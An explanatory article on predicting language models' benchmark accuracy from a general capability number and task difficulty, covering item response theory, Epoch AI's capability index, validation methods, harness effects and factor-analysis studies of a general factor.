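# Predicting the zero-shot accuracy of language models from general capability and task difficulty

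## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions in ordinary words. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known way of marking the answers. The result is usually an accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Running every model on every benchmark would take too much time and money, so researchers look for ways to predict accuracy instead. Most of their methods give each model a number for its general capability and each task a number for its difficulty, then combine the two in a formula.

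The data come as a score table, with models as rows, benchmarks or single questions as columns, and results in the cells. Real score tables are mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of the table. After they dropped the models and benchmarks with few results, the table had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of its cells filled.

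An invented table, small enough to work through by hand, has the same problem:

| | General knowledge | School mathematics | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 30% | 26% |
| Model B | 66% | 48% | 33% |
| Model C | 78% | 66% | 45% |
| Model D | 88% | 82% | ? |

The average of the science column, 35%, is a poor prediction for the empty cell because Model D beats the other three models on everything else. A straight line that relates science to mathematics across Models A, B and C gives 53%. Suppose Model D is then tested and scores 63%, 10 points above the line's prediction. Part of the error comes from the chance level, the score a model would get by guessing. If every science question has four options, this is about 25%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes for tests of this format. Model A scores close to the chance level, and scores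 rise faster once models are above it, which a straight line cannot represent. This is one reason most of the research uses an S-shaped logistic curve.

### Accuracy belongs to a model and a test setup

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of accuracy as the mean score over all questions in a benchmark, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. This definition does not specify how the tester presents the questions to the model.

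Zero-shot accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when the prompt (the text the model receives) contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples before the question. Step-by-step prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It can be used with either kind of prompt, and many recent models reason this way without being asked. Much of the research uses few-shot or step-by-step scores, or mixes them with zero-shot scores in one table, and a formula that fits one kind of score may not fit another.

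A prompt's wording also affects the score. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, warn that models can be so sensitive to phrasing that it is hard to tell a weak model from a bad prompt. One of their two test collections had a single prompt per task, but for the other they averaged over many prompts and reported the spread.

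When models act over many steps, the surrounding software can matter more than the wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score is not strictly an accuracy, because it also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tests models with two harnesses, which are programs that pass tasks to a model and handle its replies. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

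The ranking of models can also change. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, where the ARC-AGI-3 column mixes setups, Astra scores 100% and Fable 97.72%. The effect of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model deliberates, also depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra of 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the adapted harness, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning switched off.

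A table that mixes scores from different harnesses can easily mislead. Many outlets set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first figure comes from the adapted harness and the second from the standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Sol's score also depends on its settings. OpenAI got 38.3% from it with two settings that keep its reasoning between steps and summarise old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

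No single capability number for "GPT-5.6 Sol" can account for both 7.8% and 38.3%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one setting per model, usually the one its developer highlights, and accept that the scores they keep still differ in prompting, reasoning budget and harness. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) instead uses 421 model configurations, so one model can have several rows.

Even a fixed setup leaves some noise. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, scores change by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 points between harnesses on some benchmarks. Scores also depend on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, a test of 200 independent questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A predictor that comes within 3 or 4 points on such a test may have little room to improve.

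### Capability and difficulty

Latent capability is a number for a model's general ability. It is called latent because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the model's scores. Task difficulty is the corresponding number for a question or a whole benchmark. Researchers can infer difficulty from models' results or measure it without them, for instance by timing people on the same task. The choice matters for forecasting because a benchmark that no model has taken yet has no results to infer difficulty from.

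Many formulas also include a slope, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises as capability passes difficulty. In test theory, the branch of psychology that studies exams, the slope is called discrimination. A question with a steep slope separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. On a question with a flat slope, strong models do hardly better than weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

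Two statistical methods can help assess whether one capability number is enough. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this for the remaining variation, with each new combination uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved variables produce the correlations between benchmarks, and it separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. When a single dimension accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor. A strong general factor makes a single capability number look reasonable, but it does not by itself determine how large the errors will be on a new test.

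### Measures of accuracy and correlation

The straight line from the invented table gives a science score for all four models, so each of the common measures can be computed on the same data.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the line | 25% | 35% | 44% | 53% |
| Actual accuracy | 26% | 33% | 45% | 63% |

The point error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points. The gaps here are 1, 2, 1 and 10, so the point error is 3.5. Some researchers, such as Zeng and Papailiopoulos, report the median gap instead. The median here is only 1.5 points, because one large miss barely affects the median. Root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap, gives large misses extra weight. Here it is 5.1 points.

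R² compares the errors with those of a lazy rival that predicts the average actual score for every model:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the actual scores from their average)

A perfect predictor scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and a predictor worse than the baseline scores below 0. The line scores 0.87. Ho and colleagues got negative values when they tried to predict how long a task a model can complete, in human working time, from its score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified alone. Some papers use the same symbol for the square of a correlation, which cannot be negative and would be 0.95 here, so readers need to check which one a study means.

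Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with their ranks, so it depends only on order. The predicted and actual scores in the table have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of exactly 1. Neither would drop if every prediction were 20 points too high.

These figures make the line look more accurate than it is. It was fitted to models A, B and C, and misses each by about one point. Model D is the only real prediction in the table, and the line misses it by 10 points. Researchers therefore prefer a held-out test, which uses models, tasks or families that played no part in fitting the predictor. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into parts, fit on all parts but one, predict that one, and repeat until they have predicted every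 part. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) divides its models into ten such parts and scores the predictions by root mean squared error. Every step of the fitting must be repeated in each round without the held-out part. Zhu leaves out one benchmark at a time and re-estimates the underlying factors in every round, because factors estimated from the full table would already contain information about the benchmark under test.

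### Four questions that a validation can answer

Predictive validity is how closely a measure forecasts results that were not used to build it. Hofmann and colleagues treat this as part of what makes a benchmark good, because scores on a benchmark that measures a real capability should predict how a model behaves beyond that benchmark. Filling the empty cell for Model D is a relatively easy validation, since the table already holds Model D's other scores and other models' scores on the same test. Harder validations withhold more of this information.

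A predictor can be tested on new questions from a benchmark that the model has partly answered. The researcher predicts the model's results on the remaining questions, which share their format and subject with the answered ones. This is mainly a way to test models on fewer questions, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats it as separate from predicting scores on benchmarks that a model has not taken.

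The phrase "unseen benchmark" can describe two different tests of a prediction method. In the weaker test, the researcher leaves the benchmark out when estimating capability, but still uses other models' scores on it to learn how capability translates into accuracy there. In the stronger test, no model has been run on the benchmark, so its difficulty has to be estimated from something other than scores.

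A random split of models does not test whether a predictor works for stronger or later models, because the fitting data then include models both weaker and stronger than the one under test, and the predictor only has to interpolate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a stricter test, predicting the scores of each of 27 models from a table that predates its release. Even this test may not require extrapolating beyond the known range, because a small new model can be weaker than last year's best.

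*Does it work for a new model family?* A family is a set of models that share a developer and training recipe, or descend from the same base model. Models in a family tend to have similar strengths, so fitting a predictor on one makes the others easier to predict. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) holds out some models to represent those that nobody has evaluated yet. How well they do so depends on whether other models from their families remain in the fitting data. Hofmann and colleagues removed relatives of their six test models before fitting. The most thorough method is leave-one-family-out, in which the researcher fits on all families but one, predicts the one left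 out, and repeats this for each family.

The people who use such forecasts need different answers from this list. Developers want to know which evaluations they can skip. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 40 benchmark results in the release of Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Kimi K2.5, with many more runs during development, and evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Developers need to predict a new model's scores on existing benchmarks, often with closely related models already in the table, and a rough estimate may be enough. Forecasters extrapolate capability over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale and project the trend three years ahead, so their forecasts are for models stronger than any in the data.

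Evaluators who track risk also use capability numbers. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 places an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" next to the assessment of AI self-improvement, according to the contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ho and colleagues propose their own scale partly to detect sudden accelerations in progress. An evaluator might go further and use such an index to predict success on a dangerous task. The task might be new and the model stronger than any before it, and a low error on random missing cells would be little evidence that the prediction is accurate in that case.

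## How capability and difficulty combine into a predicted accuracy

Most formulas that combine capability and difficulty come from item response theory, the part of test theory that relates the chance of a right answer to a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Psychologists developed it partly to compare students who had taken different tests. When researchers apply it to AI, language models take the place of the students.

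### The chance of one right answer

The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It has one number for each language model, the capability θ, and one for each question, the difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a predicted chance of a right answer, between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each further unit of capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by e, about 2.7. A model with capability θ = 1 is 2 units above a question of difficulty −1, so its predicted chance is σ(2), or 88%. On questions of difficulty 0 and 2, its chances are 73% and 27%.

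Most researchers add the slope, a, which multiplies the difference. For multiple-choice tests they also need a guessing floor, c, to represent the chance level. With both additions the formula is

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The table gives the predictions for the same model, with θ = 1.

| Difficulty of the question | Slope 1, no guessing (Rasch) | Slope 2, no guessing | Slope 1, four answer options |
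|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 45% |

A steeper slope pushes the predictions towards 0% and 100%. The guessing floor matters most for the hardest question, where it raises the predicted accuracy from 27% to 45% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.45). Leaving it out would also distort the capability estimate. Applying the Rasch formula to a score of 45% would place the model only 0.2 units below the question's difficulty, when it is a full unit below.

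### From single questions to a whole benchmark

The predicted accuracy on a benchmark is the average of the predicted chances of answering each question correctly. For the three questions in the table, without guessing, the average is 63%.

A benchmark of mixed difficulty has a flatter curve of accuracy against capability than any one of its questions, because at any capability some questions are so easy or so hard that a small improvement hardly changes the chance of success on them. For example, suppose a benchmark has three questions with difficulties −2, 0 and 2, each with a slope of 1. As capability rises from −1 to 1, the chance of success on the middle question goes from 27% to 73%, but the average over all three only goes from 35% to 65%. To get from 20% to 80%, a model needs 2.8 more units of capability for the middle question and 4.2 for the whole set.

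This is why Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a sign of how widely its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of capability precisely, while varied questions cover a wide range with more noise at each level.

Slopes differ a lot in practice. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which recent models score around 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80% accuracy, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. For a model with an ECI of 160, the formula gives 76% on WeirdML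 and 96% on ARC-AGI. With a shared slope of 0.13, it would give 87% on both, about 10 percentage points away from each of those predictions.

Summarising a benchmark with one difficulty and one slope loses some information, because an average of several logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve. The three questions in the table have an average difficulty of 0.33. Putting that number into the Rasch formula gives a predicted accuracy of 66%, instead of the 63% from averaging the predictions for each question.

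### Estimating both numbers from the same scores

Researchers estimate capabilities and difficulties together, because neither is known in advance. Suppose Model X scores 73% on one benchmark and 27% on another, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model X's capability is then 1 unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is 2 units harder. Now suppose Model Y scores 50% on the harder benchmark and has not been tested on the easier one. Its capability equals the harder benchmark's difficulty, which is 2 units above the easier one's, so its predicted score on the easier benchmark is 88%.

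With real scores, different routes through the table give conflicting answers, so a computer searches for the set of numbers that best fits all the results. For right and wrong answers to single questions, researchers usually choose the values that make the observed answers most probable. For benchmark averages, they can minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They often add a small penalty on extreme values because the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so a model with a perfect record would otherwise get an infinite capability.

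Even perfect data would not determine the scale's origin or unit. If every capability and every difficulty goes up by 5, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predictions. The predictions also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is halved and every slope is doubled. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, which means that different sets of values fit the data equally well. Researchers set the origin and unit by convention, for example by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark.

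The curve changes the prediction for Model D's missing science score in the invented table from earlier. If mathematics sets the scale, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the mathematics scores of Models A to D translate into capabilities of −0.85, −0.08, 0.66 and 1.52. With a guessing floor of 25% for science, the curve that best fits the science scores of Models A, B and C has a slope of about 1.7 and a difficulty of about 1.3. It predicts 70% for Model D, whereas the straight line predicted 53% and the actual score was 63%.

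The curve's prediction is also sensitive to the fitting method. Minimising errors in the log-odds, after removing the guessing floor, raises the prediction to 80%, because this gives much more weight to Model A's score of one point above chance. All three known science scores are on the low, flat part of the curve, where quite different slopes and difficulties fit about equally well.

### What a single capability number rules out

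If capability is a single number and every slope is positive, a more capable model has a higher predicted chance of answering each question correctly, and therefore a higher predicted accuracy on every benchmark. The formula cannot predict that one model will be better at coding and another at reading images. Because scores are noisy, a less capable model can occasionally score higher without contradicting the formula, but the same reversal across many tests would contradict it.

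The Rasch version also implies that questions rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. Letting the slope vary between questions removes this restriction. For example, a weak model with θ = −1 has a 38% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, but a 5% chance on one with difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. For a strong model with θ = 2, the second question is easier, with a 95% chance compared to 73% on the first.

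Standard estimation methods also assume that, once capability is known, success on one question carries no further information about success on another. Questions about the same passage can easily violate this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The data then contain less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

When one number is not enough, the usual remedy is to give each model several. With two skills, the formula becomes

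P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights of the two skills in a question, and d sets its difficulty. Let the first skill be coding and the second vision, with d = 1. A model with skills of 2 and 0 has a 73% chance on a pure coding question and 27% on a pure vision question. A model with skills of 0 and 2 has the opposite results. Because the formula adds the skills up, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, even on a task that needs both. Non-compensatory versions avoid this by multiplying a separate chance for each skill.

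Another approach keeps a single general capability and adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular question. In the latent space item response model, or LSIRM, models and questions have positions on a shared map, and the chance of success falls with the distance between them:

P = σ(θ − b − γ × distance)

The weight γ sets how much the distance between a model and a question matters. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 if their positions coincide. If the distance term equals 1, the chance drops to 50%. The distance term can describe reversals that don't match an obvious category such as "coding" or "vision". It is less useful for a question that no model has answered, because the positions are estimated from the answers.

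### The Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the version with a slope to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, including old models on easy benchmarks and new models on hard ones. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

with C for the model's capability, and D and α for the benchmark's difficulty and slope. They say openly that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, and chose one to see how far the simplest approach would go.

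The dataset contains 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four scores per model. This covers about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent setup, and the rest came from outside sources whose setups varied. When a model had scores from several settings, including few-shot prompts, only the highest was kept. The formula therefore predicts something closer to a model's best recorded score than to its zero-shot accuracy.

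To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. This left 253 numbers to estimate, about one for every five scores. They estimated these by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65, so the formula predicts accuracies of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. Using other benchmarks to fix the scale barely changed the results.

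They measured the fit separately for each benchmark. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are in-sample, because they fitted the formula's capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the same scores it "predicts". The figures show that one number per model can summarise much of the table, but they don't measure how well the formula would predict a missing score.

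In a cross-validation in the paper's appendix, Ho and colleagues split the data into ten parts to compare the logistic curve with a clipped line, which rises steadily with capability and stops at 0% and 100%. The logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and the clipped line 0.868, and both had root mean squared errors of about 10 percentage points. Scores change by only 1 to 3 points between identical runs, so this noise explains only a small part of the error.

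The cross-validated R² is probably higher than the in-sample averages because it pools all the benchmarks. Models score very high on some benchmarks and very low on others, so a formula can achieve a high pooled R² partly by predicting which benchmarks are easy and which are hard. This doesn't raise the averages of 0.71 and 0.81, which compare models only within each benchmark. The cross-validation is also a fairly easy test, since a model's capability can't be meaningfully estimated unless the table includes its other scores.

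The remaining errors are partly systematic. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more emphasis on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images. A single capability number per model cannot correct the pattern, because raising a Claude model's number would improve its coding predictions but worsen its GeoBench predictions.

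Deliberate tuning could cause similar errors. If developers optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, a capability estimate based on those benchmarks will be too high for predicting accuracy on other tasks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks from 2024 or later that major developers had publicly reported with ones they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which raises predicted accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large, so the result is not good evidence of tuning. However, with 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

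Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are probably too high. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of its scores are near the bottom of the curve, as with Model D's science test. Overestimating the difficulty makes the predicted accuracy of later, stronger models too low. This is unfortunate for forecasters, who usually care most about the newest and hardest benchmarks.

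### A check against human working time

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability numbers with a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. METR times people on software tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85.

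The capability number did better here than most single benchmarks. Eighteen benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data for the same analysis, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from only about ten models.

This R² was calculated on models that were not used to fit the line, unlike the R² values for individual benchmarks. However, the split was random, so closely related models can appear in both sets, and the line predicts a length of time instead of an accuracy. Errors in hours can also be large even when R² is high on a logarithmic scale. In the fitted line, each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40. An error of 0.1 units in capability, about a tenth of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5, therefore changes the predicted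 time horizon by about 45%.

### How the live index differs

Epoch AI has developed the same framework into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. The index uses the same core formula, but much else has changed.

| | Original framework (2025) | Live index |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 264 models, 59 benchmarks |
| Method | Least squares | Bayesian, with a range of plausible values for each number |
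| Fixed points | WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |
| Chance level | No guessing floor in the formula | Scores rescaled so that guessing gives 0 |
| Minimum data per model | Four scores | Four scores between 10% and 90% |

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that scores are rescaled at the top of the range as well as at the bottom. The first version of FrontierMath, for example, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers. If a perfect model can therefore score only 57%, a published score of 40% becomes 70% after rescaling. A forecaster has to undo the rescaling to predict the published score. The live index also keeps each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort, so it too predicts something other than zero-shot accuracy.

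The ECI switched to a Bayesian method in November 2026, which Barry (2026) presented in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The method starts with a broad range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the scores to narrow the ranges. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's remaining capability range, along with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the formula is right. The two models that anchor the scale have no interval because their values are fixed by convention, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to theirs.

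The new method also allows the amount of noise to depend on the expected score. If results on a benchmark typically vary by 10 points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%, because scores near 100% have little room to vary. The probability distribution that Epoch AI uses cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%.

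The choice of cut-off can affect the estimates, as Tim H argues in the title of a post from the same month, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). Suppose a model with an expected score of 90% gets everything right on a benchmark with the noise level just described. Under the formula, changing the cut-off from 99.9% to 99.99% makes that result about 25 times less probable, which pushes the fit more strongly toward raising the model's capability or lowering the benchmark's difficulty. As models improve, more benchmarks will have perfect scores, and the choice of cut-off will matter more.

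Epoch AI also partly addresses the problem of specialised models. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the mathematics version, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics version does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Five points can change a forecast considerably, since going from 145 to 150 raises the predicted score by 24 points on ARC-AGI and 10 points on WeirdML.

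These versions confirm that Claude's profile isn't an artifact of one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores. A forecaster could correct for the stable strength in software, but a correction for mathematics based on older Claude models would now make the predictions worse.

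A four-axis Bayesian version of the index estimates a separate skill on each axis: abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work on long tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicts left-out scores clearly better than a single axis does. Part of that advantage may come from the groups of people in its data, who do well on puzzles that many models fail and badly on specialist questions that the models can answer. A single axis cannot represent both patterns. The extra axes might therefore help less when predicting only the scores of language models.

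The extra skills are also hard to estimate. Only 6% of that table is filled in, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. They also tried versions in which strength in one skill cannot fully make up for weakness in another. The strictest version did not converge, and an intermediate one made worse predictions.

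The evidence favours formulas with more than one skill when there are enough scores to estimate the skills, and with separate slopes for benchmarks as different as WeirdML and ARC-AGI. It gives little basis for choosing the shape of the curve, since the logistic curve and the clipped line made almost equally good predictions.

### A scale without a natural unit

The tie between the two curves leads to an objection from Gregory Lewis. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), he argues that the distances between models on such a scale come from the choice of curve, not the data. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, raising accuracy from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, and so does raising it from 88% to 95%. On a clipped line, the second gain takes less than a third as much capability as the first. If both curves fit the scores equally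 well, we cannot tell from the scores which distances are right.

The Rasch formula makes the same point without changing a single prediction. Replace each capability θ by T = e^θ, and each difficulty b by B = e^b. The formula then becomes

P = T ÷ (T + B)

The chance of success on every question is the same as before, so a model with θ = 1 still has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0. But models at 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new scale, e^θ, so progress that looked steady now looks exponential.

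Epoch AI, by contrast, describes its index as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. Lewis compares the question of whether such gains are equal to asking whether the difference between IQs of 85 and 100 is the same amount of "smarter" as the difference between 130 and 145. The answer follows from how psychologists constructed the IQ scale.

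Lewis considers two solutions and finds both inadequate. Researchers could collect only questions with equal slopes and use the Rasch formula, in which a unit of capability always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. That would give a real unit for success at answering the questions, but not for the ability the questions are supposed to measure. Or they could use Mokken scaling, which drops the assumption that all benchmarks share one shape of curve, but this would give only the order of the models, not the distances between them. In this case the order carries most of the information, since Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between the models' ECI values and their ranks.

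The objection matters little for predicting accuracy within the range of the data. The forecast is a percentage, so its meaning doesn't depend on the units of capability, and it stays the same if the scale is relabelled and the curve is changed to match. Even curves that really do differ, such as the logistic curve and the clipped line, can give nearly the same predictions where there are plenty of scores, though they diverge at the extremes. Lewis notes that the chess rating system switched to a logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the old curve predicted. AI benchmark results are noisier at the extremes, so they are less able to show which curve fits better.

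The meaning of the scale can also drift. Lewis points out that many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks. General capability may therefore now mean something closer to skill at those subjects. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, and steeper slopes could have other causes, such as a lack of data on older benchmarks. If he is right, a capability number from recent benchmarks will predict accuracy less well on other kinds of tasks. The check against human working time is also weaker for the live index, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks.

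The missing unit matters for measuring progress. A claim that capability grew by 0.55 units a year, or that growth has sped up, treats equal distances on the scale as equal improvements. Forecasts for future models can depend on the same assumption. If the best model has a capability of 2.65 today and the best model a year ago had 2.10, extending a straight line for three years gives 4.30, which predicts 57% accuracy on a benchmark with difficulty 4 and slope 1. Extending a straight line on the exponential scale and converting back gives 3.47, which predicts 37%. Both scales fit every score so far equally well. A longer record can show which scale makes past progress closer to a straight line, as Ho and colleagues found for theirs, but it cannot guarantee that the line will stay straight.

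## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

A single capability number is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The most direct check is to correlate the benchmarks in an existing table of model scores. Psychologists have done this with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated and proposed a general factor to explain it. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

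The correlation is usually higher for language models. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. Some pairs may share as few as five models, and with five models two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 by chance about 12% of the time. The correlation also depends on which years the models come from, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

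The average correlation puts a floor under the first principal component. For k benchmarks with an average Pearson correlation of r, the first component accounts for at least

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the variation in scores, once every benchmark has the same spread. For twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.73, this is 75%. The formula helps in comparing studies that seem to disagree about how many factors there are.

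### One factor, three or eight

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the first factor analysis of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) instead found a strong general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

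Later studies disagree on the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found one, but argues that it has weakened since 2024.

| | Models | Tests | Prompts | Method | Result |
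|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Few-shot | Factor analysis | Three factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Few-shot | Factor analysis | General factor with 66%, plus one smaller factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Average of three prompts per task | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Mixed, from published reports | Principal components | One component with 90% |
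| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Published scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |

All these results describe the same scores that produced the factors. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and models and the rule for deciding how many factors to keep.

The choice of tests affects which factors appear, because a factor can only appear if several tests measure it. In the table that Burnell and colleagues used, all four tests with high loadings on the language-modelling factor (strong links to it) measured how well a model predicts or judges text rather than how well it answers questions. The other tables contain few or no such tests, so they were unlikely to reproduce the factor.

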